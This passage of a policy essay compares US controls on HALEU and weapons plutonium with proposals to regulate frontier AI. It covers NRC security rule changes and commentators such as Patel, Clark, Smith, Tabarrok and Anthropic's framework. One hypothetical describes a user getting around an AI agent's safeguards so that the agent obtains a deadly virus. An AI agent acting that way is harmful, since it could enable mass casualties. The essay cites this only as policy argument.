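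Jill Hruby replied for the government in January 2025. She ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for weapons and nonproliferation. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that her agency had regularly evaluated HALEU, that the results were largely classified, and that it was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report. She left office that month with the rest of the Biden administration.

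Outsiders can't settle how hard a HALEU weapon would be to build, because the best evidence is secret. But guarding large amounts of HALEU more heavily is easier to justify than lowering the limit, because extra guards cost money but don't rule out any reactor design or push developers toward plutonium.

Before either measure, in February 2026, the NRC (2026) issued the first commercial license for a HALEU fuel plant. It allows TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor company X-energy, to make fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The license was also the country's first for a Category II fuel plant, and the agency issued it three months ahead of schedule, nearly four years after the company first applied. It covers two plants for 40 years, and the NRC must inspect each one before any uranium arrives, according to X-energy's *TRISO-X Receives First-Ever Part 70 HALEU Fuel Fabrication License* (2026).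 The company says the plants would support 144 planned reactors. Those reactors would need regular shipments of HALEU to many sites, whereas until now a few research reactors have used small amounts.

### Weapons plutonium for reactor companies

The Energy Department had planned to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium by mixing it with other material and burying it in New Mexico. In Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, Trump told the department to "halt the surplus plutonium dilute and dispose program," except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. He directed it to process the plutonium instead and offer it to industry "in a form that can be utilized for the fabrication of fuel."

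In October 2025 the department invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*. By the IAEA's measure, that is

$$\frac{19{,}000\ \text{kg}}{8\ \text{kg}} = 2{,}375\ \text{significant quantities}$$

and it is 9,500 times the weight at which Category I begins. A likely recipient was Oklo, a reactor startup whose former chairman is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

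Using plutonium as fuel can be a reasonable way to dispose of it. A reactor consumes some of the plutonium and leaves the rest in used fuel that is too radioactive to steal easily. The United States spent years building a plant to make such fuel at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina before the Energy Department canceled it in 2018. But someone has to ship and process the plutonium first, and even small measurement errors matter at this stage. At a plant handling two tonnes of plutonium a year, a 0.5% measurement error would amount to 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity.

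Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-wrote the HALEU article, told the Financial Times that the offer would worry him less if he could trust the government "to impose the right standards." The Steady State, a group of former national-security officials, warned in *Plutonium Giveaway Another Rash Step* that the offer could undermine longstanding American policy against the spread of weapons material. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reported experts' warnings that the plan was risky and noted that no American reactor now runs on mixed plutonium and uranium fuel.

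nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in "Advanced Negotiations" to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which reported in May that a deal would be the first to make weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies. The article speaks of more than 50 tons, probably because it counts the whole surplus. In June the Department of Energy (2026) confirmed that negotiations were under way to "potentially" turn the plutonium from a costly liability into "a national energy asset." No company is known to have received any of it.

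### Reprocessing and enrichment

American companies have been free to propose reprocessing plants since Reagan lifted Carter's deferral in 1981, but none has built one. Executive Order 14302 called for a report within 240 days on a national policy for used fuel and the changes in law it would require (State of Oklahoma, *Executive Order 14302*). In January 2026 the Energy Department asked states whether they would host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses," which could include enrichment and reprocessing. On December 3, Patel (2026) reported in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* that the department had chosen the three states to start drafting agreements.

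Nuclear News (2026) also reported early in the year that the Energy Department had restarted uranium recovery from used fuel at Savannah River, and that LIS Technologies had announced plans for a $1.38 billion enrichment plant in Oak Ridge. The company expects the plant to be the country's first commercial one to enrich uranium with lasers. The plant raises the same proliferation questions as GE Hitachi's abandoned laser project.

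In June 2026 the NRC proposed a clearer way to license reprocessing plants. In 2009 its staff had identified 23 gaps in the existing rules, and in 2021 the agency dropped an attempt to fill some of them because no company planned to apply. Under the new proposal, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a company could get one license to build and run a plant instead of going through Part 50's two steps. The applicant would have to identify the gaps that matter for its technology and propose conditions to fill them.

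The NRC says this would result in "an equivalent level of safety and security." That may be true, because the proposal keeps the mandatory hearing, the ban on foreign control and the requirement for a program to account for the plutonium. But the NRC would decide the missing requirements case by case, so nobody can check the claim until a company applies. The agency also wrote lighter procedures for reprocessing plants that fall outside the legal definition of a "production facility," though it says it knows of no technology that would qualify.

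### Guards, drills and accounts

The NRC also proposed overhauling its security rules in June 2026. Together with changes to drug testing and work-hour rules, this would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for industry. That is about five times what the NRC expects replacing ALARA to save, so critics who care mainly about cost have more to gain from changing the security rules.

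Most of the overhaul concerns sabotage. The NRC would drop the current requirement that power reactors have at least ten armed responders. With NRC approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside responders. A reactor would be exempt from most of the sabotage rules if its owner showed that no attack of the kind the NRC plans for could cause a dangerous release, even without guards or operators to stop it. A consistent opponent of reactor licensing might ask for something close to this exemption, because it relaxes protection where an attack would not endanger the neighbors but keeps the rules against theft of the reactor's fuel.

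Other parts do affect bomb material. Plants with Category I quantities of HEU or plutonium now hold four security exercises a year, and the NRC would require at most three. Each shift would take part in a full mock attack once every three years. The stated reason is to make the requirements "align with the approach taken for power reactors." But a power reactor's guards protect against sabotage, while the guards at the Erwin plant in Tennessee also have to stop someone from leaving with HEU, so the approach used for reactors may not be enough there.

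The NRC would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout its security rules, including the general standard for Category I sites. It says its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases were "functionally equivalent." If so, the change does nothing by itself, though the new wording may make it easier for a company to argue for fewer guards.

For HALEU in Category II, the proposal is mostly stricter than the current rules, which date from 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered extra protection at fuel plants with Category I or III material, but no Category II fuel plant existed then. The new rule would require "prompt" instead of "early" detection and measures to "mitigate and delay the bulk theft" of the material. These requirements meet part of Kemp and colleagues' complaint, but the rule still wouldn't require a site to prevent theft.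 The NRC could add or remove measures for particular plants, so the strength of the rule would depend on those decisions. The NRC says existing licensees, which now include TRISO-X, already meet the new objectives.

The NRC would delete the special security provisions for reactors that use plutonium fuel because they "have never been applied to any applicant or licensee." The timing is odd, since the Energy Department is trying to get reactor companies to use plutonium. But the provisions also exempt these reactors from the full Category I rules for that fuel, so deleting them might make the requirements stricter unless the NRC writes a new exemption.

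The accounting changes are small. Companies would have four months instead of two to report changes in how they account for HEU or plutonium, if those changes don't need the NRC's prior approval. They would still have to count the material as before.

The table lists these and several smaller proposals.

| NRC proposal, 2026 | What it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum of ten armed responders at power reactors | Sabotage | Looser |
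| Exemption from most sabotage rules if no attack could cause a dangerous release | Sabotage | Looser, with theft rules kept |
| Full background screening of workers before fuel goes into a new reactor, not before it reaches the site | Sabotage and theft of fresh fuel | Looser |
| Fewer exercises at Category I plants | Weapons material | Looser |
| New theft rules for Category II | HALEU | Stricter aims, flexible methods |
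| Deletion of special provisions for plutonium fuel at reactors | Weapons material | Unclear |
| Four months to report changes in HEU or plutonium accounting | Weapons material | Slightly looser |
| Twelve months, not two, to report security-plan changes that don't weaken protection at fuel plants | Sabotage and theft | Slightly looser |
| No separate construction approval for plutonium fuel plants | Mostly safety | Looser |
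| No alarm for an accidental chain reaction where physics rules one out | Safety | Looser |

The change to background screening shows how a rule written for ordinary fuel can leave a gap when applied to HALEU. The NRC reasons that the danger from fresh fuel starts to rise only when workers load it into the reactor. That is true of accidents and sabotage, but HALEU is easiest to steal before loading, because it isn't yet intensely radioactive. The theft rules would still cover it then, so the gap may be small.

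In April, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposed easing protection for "category 1 and category 2" radioactive material. These categories cover radioactive sources such as those in hospitals and industry, which a terrorist could use to spread contamination but not to cause a nuclear explosion. They are separate from the categories for plutonium and HEU, so the proposal is not another change to controls on bomb material.

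### The Energy Department's pilot reactors

Companies can avoid some NRC rules, at least temporarily, by testing reactors under the Energy Department. The department chose 11 projects for its pilot program in August 2025. Oklo's test reactor in Texas first sustained a chain reaction a year later, and the department cleared it for full operation in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

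Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* says the department reportedly revised many of its safety and security directives in secret to speed up these reactors. The article doesn't separate protection against sabotage from protection against theft. The secrecy is itself a problem, because the public had no chance to comment on these revisions, as it can on the NRC's plan for HEU drills.

A related program covers plants that make fuel for the test reactors. The NRC's materials proposal confirms that these "pilot fuel lines" need no NRC license as long as they aren't commercial. Lawyers for Last Energy, Valar and Deep Fission had assured a Texas court that the NRC would still control the fuel if their reactors were exempt from licensing, but the Energy Department controls fuel made in a pilot line. Oklo is also in the fuel program, so if it made plutonium fuel there, the department's directives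 would apply instead of the NRC's Category I rules. The department has guarded plutonium for decades and may do it well, but it would also be promoting the project.

### How the critics of the NRC have responded

In its September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance says many of the proposals would make licensing more efficient but that the NRC "must put guardrails in place." It also wants the agency to publish its staff's recommendations and the commissioners' votes. Its colleague McGuire describes the alliance as generally supportive of the materials rule. The alliance's summaries of its comments cover construction, quality assurance and the pilot program, but not the exercises at HEU plants or the new deadline for reporting accounting changes.

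Harsher critics, such as Devanney and Andreessen, seem to have said little about this. McEntush had already called for easier access to enriched fuel and praised recycled plutonium, so the administration is giving him much of what he wanted. Citing Peter Thiel on the link between reactors and bombs is also awkward, because he joined the board of General Matter, an enrichment company that has leased a long-idle fuel facility at Hanford from the Energy Department.

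If most critics took strict controls on bomb material for granted, the plutonium offer was a good occasion to say so. Their silence doesn't prove they approve of the offer, but it makes their support for those controls harder to rely on.

### Why deregulation reached bomb material

The principle behind the combined position didn't require these changes. Anyone who wants the government to control whatever could destroy a city, or who wants tight control of weapons-usable material, has good reason to oppose sending weapons plutonium to startups, or at least to insist on the strictest guarding. Devanney is an exception, because he tolerates reprocessing abroad and so has little basis for objecting to it at home.

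The fuel needs of new reactors explain much more. A small fast reactor needs HALEU or plutonium however the government licenses it. But Last Energy's reactor and the large ones at Vogtle run on ordinary LEU, so licensing them faster creates no demand for either material. An advocate could ask for lighter licensing only for reactors that use fuel enriched below 10%, and leave HALEU and plutonium under stricter rules. The rush to supply HALEU may also be premature. Government auditors found commercial demand for it uncertain, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO report analyzes nuclear fuel efforts in national security and commercial sectors*.

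Some of the smaller changes came about because the NRC writes the rules for both reactors and bomb material. Executive Order 14300 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens in its "reactor security rules and requirements." The NRC went further and proposed fewer exercises at HEU plants, which aren't reactors. Its proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would amend federal rules on material licensing, guarding, accounting and IAEA safeguards, though some of those amendments are probably routine cross-references. The NRC also proposed the stricter theft rules for HALEU, so having one agency write both sets of rules doesn't always weaken controls.

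The plutonium offer came from the White House and the Energy Department, not the NRC. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) says the government's main nonproliferation office also uses its expertise "to accelerate the American commercial nuclear industry." Some of that work, such as diluting surplus HEU into HALEU, reduces the danger. Still, officials who must promote the industry have less reason to tell it that a fuel is too dangerous to use. Moving the NRC's rules on guarding and accounting to another agency might have kept the HEU exercises out of the overhaul, but it wouldn't have stopped the president from offering plutonium to startups.

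## Who would draw the same line in AI?

A government could treat AI the way many critics of the NRC want it to treat nuclear technology. It would leave the release of AI models for ordinary use by the public and businesses mostly free of licensing, but strictly control a few narrow catastrophic capabilities, such as substantial help with weapons of mass destruction.

Among the critics of reactor licensing, only Adam Thierer comes close to saying this. Most other people who use the nuclear comparison write about AI and say little about reactors. Much of their argument dates from March 2026, after the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk." Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared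 AI to nuclear weapons, so people asked why a private company should be allowed to own AI.

### Controlling only the dangerous part

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a bomb. He writes that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialization, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialization also produced bombers, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons, and free societies regulated those weapons without taking over every factory. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a human did them. He also wants laws to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance.

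Patel's history supports a stricter rule than the one he draws from it. Governments banned nuclear attacks, but they also made it illegal to hold plutonium without permission, whatever the owner plans to do with it. A ban on destructive uses relies on punishment afterwards, which won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack. In AI, a closer equivalent of plutonium controls would be keeping certain capabilities out of public models. Patel notes that safeguards against bioweapons cost money, so companies may neglect them unless their competitors adopt them too, but he doesn't say who should require them.

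Dwarkesh Patel is reluctant to give the job to a regulator. Anthropic has suggested that the most advanced AI might need rules "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to those for software. He takes this to mean an NRC for AI, and objects that officials could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" however they want. They might call a model manipulative because it criticizes the president's tariffs, or a threat to national security because it refuses to help with surveillance. Critics of ALARA also complain about vague standards, but their concern is cost rather than political abuse. A limit on nuclear material, set in grams, is much harder to abuse, so Patel's objection is weaker against narrow AI controls if the forbidden capabilities can be defined precisely.

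Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, offers an example of such a control. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), Derek Thompson asked him why private firms should build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons, which American companies may not build for themselves. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once. He said society has to decide which of these products people can have, and that some things "absolutely should only be the domain of government." Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration to test what its models understood about nuclear technology, and used the results to avoid releasing models with knowledge of nuclear weapons.

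Nuclear weapons are the easiest case for this approach, because someone who learned bomb design from an AI model would still need plutonium or HEU. The United States also classifies weapon designs and restricts exports of nuclear know-how under Part 810, so a reader of Noahpinion, a newsletter by the economics writer Noah Smith, went too far in arguing that governments regulate the physical process of making a bomb and leave the information alone. But the main safeguard is control of the material, and biological weapons require no equally scarce ingredient. Clark says most of the industry is taking the same approach to biological weapons. He adds that some of the relevant capabilities could greatly speed up biology, so companies and governments would have to decide who gets access to them.

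Derek Thompson pressed Clark on why the nuclear comparison should apply to export controls but not to private ownership. Clark answered that only some of the factory's products resemble weapons. That is a good reason to let the public buy the other products, but it doesn't settle who should run the factory. An enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, and arms controllers want to inspect it whatever its owner plans to sell. By that logic, Anthropic could sell its models freely, but someone outside the company would have to check what the models can do before the company removes the dangerous parts.

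Thierer's account is less detailed. His general test for restricting a technology allows restrictions when the harms could be catastrophic, and *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) applies similar thinking to AI. According to R Street's summary of the study, he accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. He calls global control of AI as a whole unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power would give up algorithmic capabilities while its rivals might be advancing theirs. In a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he expected informal cooperation among international bodies to keep playing a role.

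The nuclear record fits the first half of this better than the second. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no date for the major powers to disarm, but they still agreed to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. The United States and China could similarly refuse any limit on their own military AI and still agree to keep the public from getting AI help with biological weapons. Thierer's argument about rival powers doesn't rule out such an agreement.

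### If AI itself is the weapon

A narrow restriction on AI makes sense only if the danger is confined to a narrow part of it. Noah Smith (2026), in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, doubts that it is. He argues that early chatbots could only teach people to do harm, but AI agents can now carry out long tasks themselves. He imagines a furious teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards and has it obtain a deadly virus from a laboratory. The agent would use the same abilities, such as planning and dealing with suppliers, that make it useful to a business.

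Smith compares AI agents to weapons and to cars. Americans can own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, because some weapons are too destructive for private hands. They can own cars, although a driver could kill a crowd of people, because controlling cars like guns would wreck the economy. AI agents could bring huge economic benefits, which favors treating them like cars. But Smith suspects that governments have left them alone mainly because nobody has yet used one for mass murder, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 11, 2001.

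The comparison with cars doesn't support a narrow line either. Governments license drivers, register vehicles and set crash standards, which is closer to reactor licensing than to plutonium controls. Smith complains that the public has AI agents "with no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control," but doesn't say what rules he wants.

His example also suggests a narrower answer. The teenager's plan depends on a laboratory that makes and ships the virus, so the government could require laboratories to check their orders and customers. That would resemble guarding HEU, and it would leave ordinary uses of AI alone. But it wouldn't help with his other examples, such as cyberattacks that crash cars or turn industrial robots against people, because those attacks may require nothing scarcer than a computer.

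Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was more concerned with who controls AI than with what the public can do with it. Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* says he found Anthropic's concerns in the Pentagon dispute legitimate but its position intolerable. If a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company." He admitted that current models didn't rival the military. But he argued that if Amodei was right about where AI was heading, Anthropic would have to leave the final decisions to elected officials, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

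Noah Smith agrees, because a state can't make laws or protect people if a private group can defeat it by force. Gruber (2026) objects that Congress, which is supposed to make such decisions, was absent from the dispute. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the military had good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms but should have just canceled the contract. He argued that by threatening to ruin the company, the government signaled to every American business that its property was safe only while it obeyed.

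Dwarkesh Patel replies to Thompson that several companies can build advanced AI, so the government can buy it from someone else. He concedes that if a single company became able to build robot armies and take over the world, it couldn't remain private. So he and Thompson disagree mainly about how many companies will be at the frontier. If there are several, the government has less need to seize any one of them, but Smith would still worry, because he would see a small group of companies with superhuman AI as rival warlords.

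Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz turned Thompson's argument into a story. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), a private company called McBombalds, which sells fast food and weapons, has built the atomic bomb by 1945. President Truman wants to buy two. The company offers him bombs with a switch that disarms them near cities, but keeps its own arsenal and the power to disable the switch. Torenberg thinks anyone who believes AI is this dangerous can't treat it as ordinary private property, and must explain why someone other than the government should control it.

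The story works as an argument against letting a company keep its own arsenal, but it gives Truman no reason to seize the restaurants. The McBombalds problem is compatible with Clark's approach, in which the government controls the weapons and the public buys the other products. It would defeat that approach only if the company couldn't make hamburgers without also making bombs. This may be true of the most capable AI models, since the same model can write spreadsheets and find security flaws in software.

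The United States also uses an arrangement that isn't among Thompson's two options. Private contractors make HEU fuel for the Navy under government license, but they don't decide where the submarines go. An AI company could similarly supply the military without controlling its decisions, and still refuse particular contracts, as long as the military could turn to another supplier.

### Would you open-source the Manhattan Project?

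Two years earlier, two investors had argued over whether anyone should be able to download advanced AI. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into the AI company OpenAI in 2019, defended the company when Elon Musk sued it. Marc Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied, "would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and said that AI was more serious for national security (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla worried mainly about an economic and technological war with China.

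*Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen was mocking OpenAI's turn toward secrecy when he wrote that the government must nationalize the company immediately. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he argued, OpenAI should have had security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese," and he assumed that China was already downloading American research every night. Andreessen then called every part of the idea absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math," and said companies and open-source developers should be free to pursue AI.

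Andreessen did expose a weakness in Khosla's position. Keeping a model's code private does little for national security if foreign spies can steal it, and a company that followed the Manhattan Project's example would also have to accept government control. Khosla agreed that advanced AI companies needed more security, with government help, but he didn't want to slow them down. His investment gave him a reason to prefer closed models. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm also invests in AI.

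Andreessen's "It's math" is a poor answer, because a bomb design is also mostly physics and mathematics, and governments keep it secret. Publishing a bomb design would be less dangerous than handing out plutonium, but an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is closer to a finished machine than to a textbook. Whether releasing a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, yet Andreessen rejects the nuclear comparison without saying whether any narrow capability should be off-limits.

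### How AI differs from uranium

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads people about what governments can control. They say AI has a much wider range of uses. Nuclear weapons also give a country a sudden advantage as soon as it has one, whereas the advantage from AI depends on how good the AI is. Most importantly, AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else.

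Horowitz and Kahn describe nonproliferation as an export cartel, which can work only while its members control something that nobody else can get. In AI, the best candidate is computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China, expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

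They make nuclear nonproliferation sound easier than it was. Uranium ore isn't especially rare. The hard part is enriching it, which is an industrial skill, like making chips, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's copied designs helped it spread. Advanced chipmaking is arguably more concentrated than enrichment. The sudden advantage from a bomb is also less clear than they suggest, since Iran gained influence just by getting close to one. A commenter who said he had worked on nonproliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s objected that governments had long since lost control of plutonium and uranium, and pointed to the nine countries with nuclear weapons.

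A better reason to doubt the comparison is that people can copy software. Someone who steals eight kilograms of plutonium has only that much, and the owner can notice the loss, whereas someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place and can make a million more copies. Nuclear controls can tolerate small losses because a few grams of plutonium aren't enough for a bomb, but one stolen copy of a dangerous model could be enough to cause the harm that controls are meant to prevent.

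The dangers of AI are also harder to estimate. Participants in a discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons as comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military uses. Governments set the significant quantities for plutonium after building and testing bombs, but nobody has comparable experience with an AI-assisted biological attack.

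Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing institutions and technical standards, citing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as one model. But the FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, a requirement much like reactor licensing. Rejecting nonproliferation as a model for AI is therefore not an argument for free deployment. It may even weaken the case for free deployment, because if nobody can control the dangerous ingredient separately, a worried government may try to control the whole product.

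### Can governments be trusted with the line?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, would object to letting any government draw the line. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that governments will handle long-term global risks badly because they care about the next election, military rivals and well-organized interest groups. In one of his main examples, nuclear technology, governments raced to build weapons that could destroy civilization while they "cracked down on civilian use." He expects regulators to slow down useful AI products in the same way while armies keep the dangerous ones.

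His description only partly fits American reactors. New rules in the 1970s explain some of the increase in their costs, but the government had earlier promoted private reactors by supplying cheap enriched uranium and capping liability.

Governments also controlled the spread of nuclear weapons better than Tabarrok suggests. American pressure, for example, helped end the programs in Taiwan and South Korea. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) overstates this success when it credits the world with preventing the weapons' use and spread. The United States used two in 1945, though nobody has used one in war since, and nine countries now have them.

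Tabarrok's stronger point is that whoever draws the line will probably exempt themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, and a law against dangerous AI capabilities would probably not apply to the Pentagon. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this worry some support. According to Dwarkesh Patel, officials threatened the company with a procurement rule meant for Chinese equipment and a 1950 law meant to keep factories running during the Korean War.

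Tabarrok also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where David Mathers replied that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions. Mathers added that slowing commercial AI would also slow military AI, which depends on the same basic research. Nuclear history was different because the military developed the technology first. In 2023, by contrast, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

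Tabarrok also argues that good intentions can produce harmful laws. In 1970, environmentalists won a federal law requiring environmental reviews, which now delays solar and wind farms. He adds that even careful advocates can't control how politicians use their warnings. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might end humanity and suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Another commenter, tlevin, cited the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline as counterexamples, and said Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules are more likely to resemble the failures.

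When asked why companies would do better than governments, Tabarrok gave the example of a farmer about to retire. The farmer won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This reasoning works for damage to the farmer's own land, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares. The same limit applies to a reactor's owner, so Tabarrok's argument gives a reason to distrust regulators but not to trust companies with catastrophic risks.

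### Looser rules for reactors, stricter rules for AI

Other people think governments have overregulated reactors, drugs and housing, but want strict rules for AI. As with the nuclear critics, it is easier to find the reasoning than someone who has published both views in detail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of AI regulation know it often goes wrong. He included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of human extinction. Kokotajlo wrote that they favor regulation anyway because they expect unregulated artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, to turn out even worse. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

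AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers some reassurance to people with this view. It says that the NRC tightened its rules until new reactors became uneconomical, which probably slowed American economic growth but didn't turn the country into a police state. One could therefore accept similar overregulation of AI in exchange for safety. But overregulating nuclear power did serious harm if nuclear plants would otherwise have replaced coal plants that killed people every year.

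Amodei comes close to drawing the same line in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wants binding rules for the most advanced models but worries that existing regulators will hold back the fields that AI speeds up. He lists energy among those fields, though he uses drug approval as his example and doesn't mention reactors.

A comparison of benefits and costs can support both halves. Kokotajlo and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, worked through it for a one-year pause in AI development. Suppose AGI would prevent a share $s$ of all deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause is worthwhile if

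$$p_0 - p_1 > 0.007 \times s$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of catastrophe without the pause, $p_1$ is the chance with it, and 0.007 is roughly the share of the population that dies each year. If AGI would prevent every death, the pause has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points. If it would prevent a tenth of them, 0.07 points is enough. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would lower the chance by ten points or more. Barnett, who put the total chance at not much more than 10%, found it plausible that a pause could clear the bar but doubted the reasons people had given.

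The same reasoning can count against a reactor review if a coal plant runs during the delay, because the extra deaths can outweigh the benefit of the added safety. So someone can oppose that review and support an AI pause on the same principles, because the possible loss from AI is so much larger.

A rule that requires permission only for things that could destroy a city also supports both strict rules for AI and opposition to reactor licensing, provided AI really is that dangerous. The argument for requiring permission when an owner couldn't pay for the possible damage doesn't support both, because the owner of a large reactor couldn't pay for a meltdown either. The principle that controls should place little burden on honest users counts against strict rules for AI, because a great many people use it for harmless work.

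This position is hard to support with evidence, because the world has about 20,000 reactor-years of experience but no record of AI killing millions. The AEC also lacked evidence in the 1950s, when it had to license reactors by judgment. People who dislike how that system developed have reason to worry about starting it again for AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Kokotajlo that rules strong enough to satisfy the most worried people might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

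Kokotajlo said he didn't want more of every kind of AI regulation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their most advanced systems can do. At the other extreme, he suggested conducting all AGI research in a single United Nations project. This closely resembles the international authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal board proposed for dangerous nuclear work.

### Amodei's proposal: licensing or material control?

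Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. He compares frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Outside experts would test models above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Limiting this power to four risks partly answers Dwarkesh Patel's fear of vague rules, although loss of control is far harder to measure than an amount of plutonium.

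Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published that month. It borrows from both kinds of nuclear rules.

| | Reactor licensing | Control of bomb material | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Every commercial reactor | Plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, by weight | Models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, if the developer is large enough |
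| What the owner must do first | Prove that a particular plant is safe enough | Get a license to hold the material | Test the model and publish a summary |
| Who checks | NRC staff | NRC or IAEA inspectors | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later a government agency |
| How the government stops a danger | Refuses a license | Refuses a license or restricts the material | Fines, or limits on releasing and using models |
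| Protection against theft | Guards and fuel accounting | Guards and accounting | Security for the model's parameters, with thefts reported within 15 days |

The framework resembles reactor licensing in reviewing a whole model, including its safeguards, for several kinds of harm. But a company wouldn't need a license for each release. It could release a model unless an agency found a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's conclusion that the model poses significant catastrophic risk. Under one option, the agency would have to persuade a court before it could act. The burden of proof would fall mostly on the government, whereas an NRC applicant has to show that a plant is safe.

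The training threshold resembles the weight thresholds for plutonium and HEU, and it could also become outdated. Enrichment plants became smaller and harder to find, and developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that the threshold may eventually have to depend on what models can do. The rules would also cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. A startup below both limits would be exempt even if its model were equally dangerous, whereas two kilograms of plutonium is Category I material whoever owns it.

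By October, Anthropic was circulating a weaker version in Congress. Under a leaked draft, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). That threshold for harm is low, since even a moderate reactor accident could cause $1 billion in damage. But the power would be hard to use because the risk must be imminent. The NRC can refuse to license a badly designed reactor even if it might run for years before melting down.

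Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and said it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats unauthorized access to a model's parameters as a critical safety incident, much as nuclear rules treat missing plutonium.

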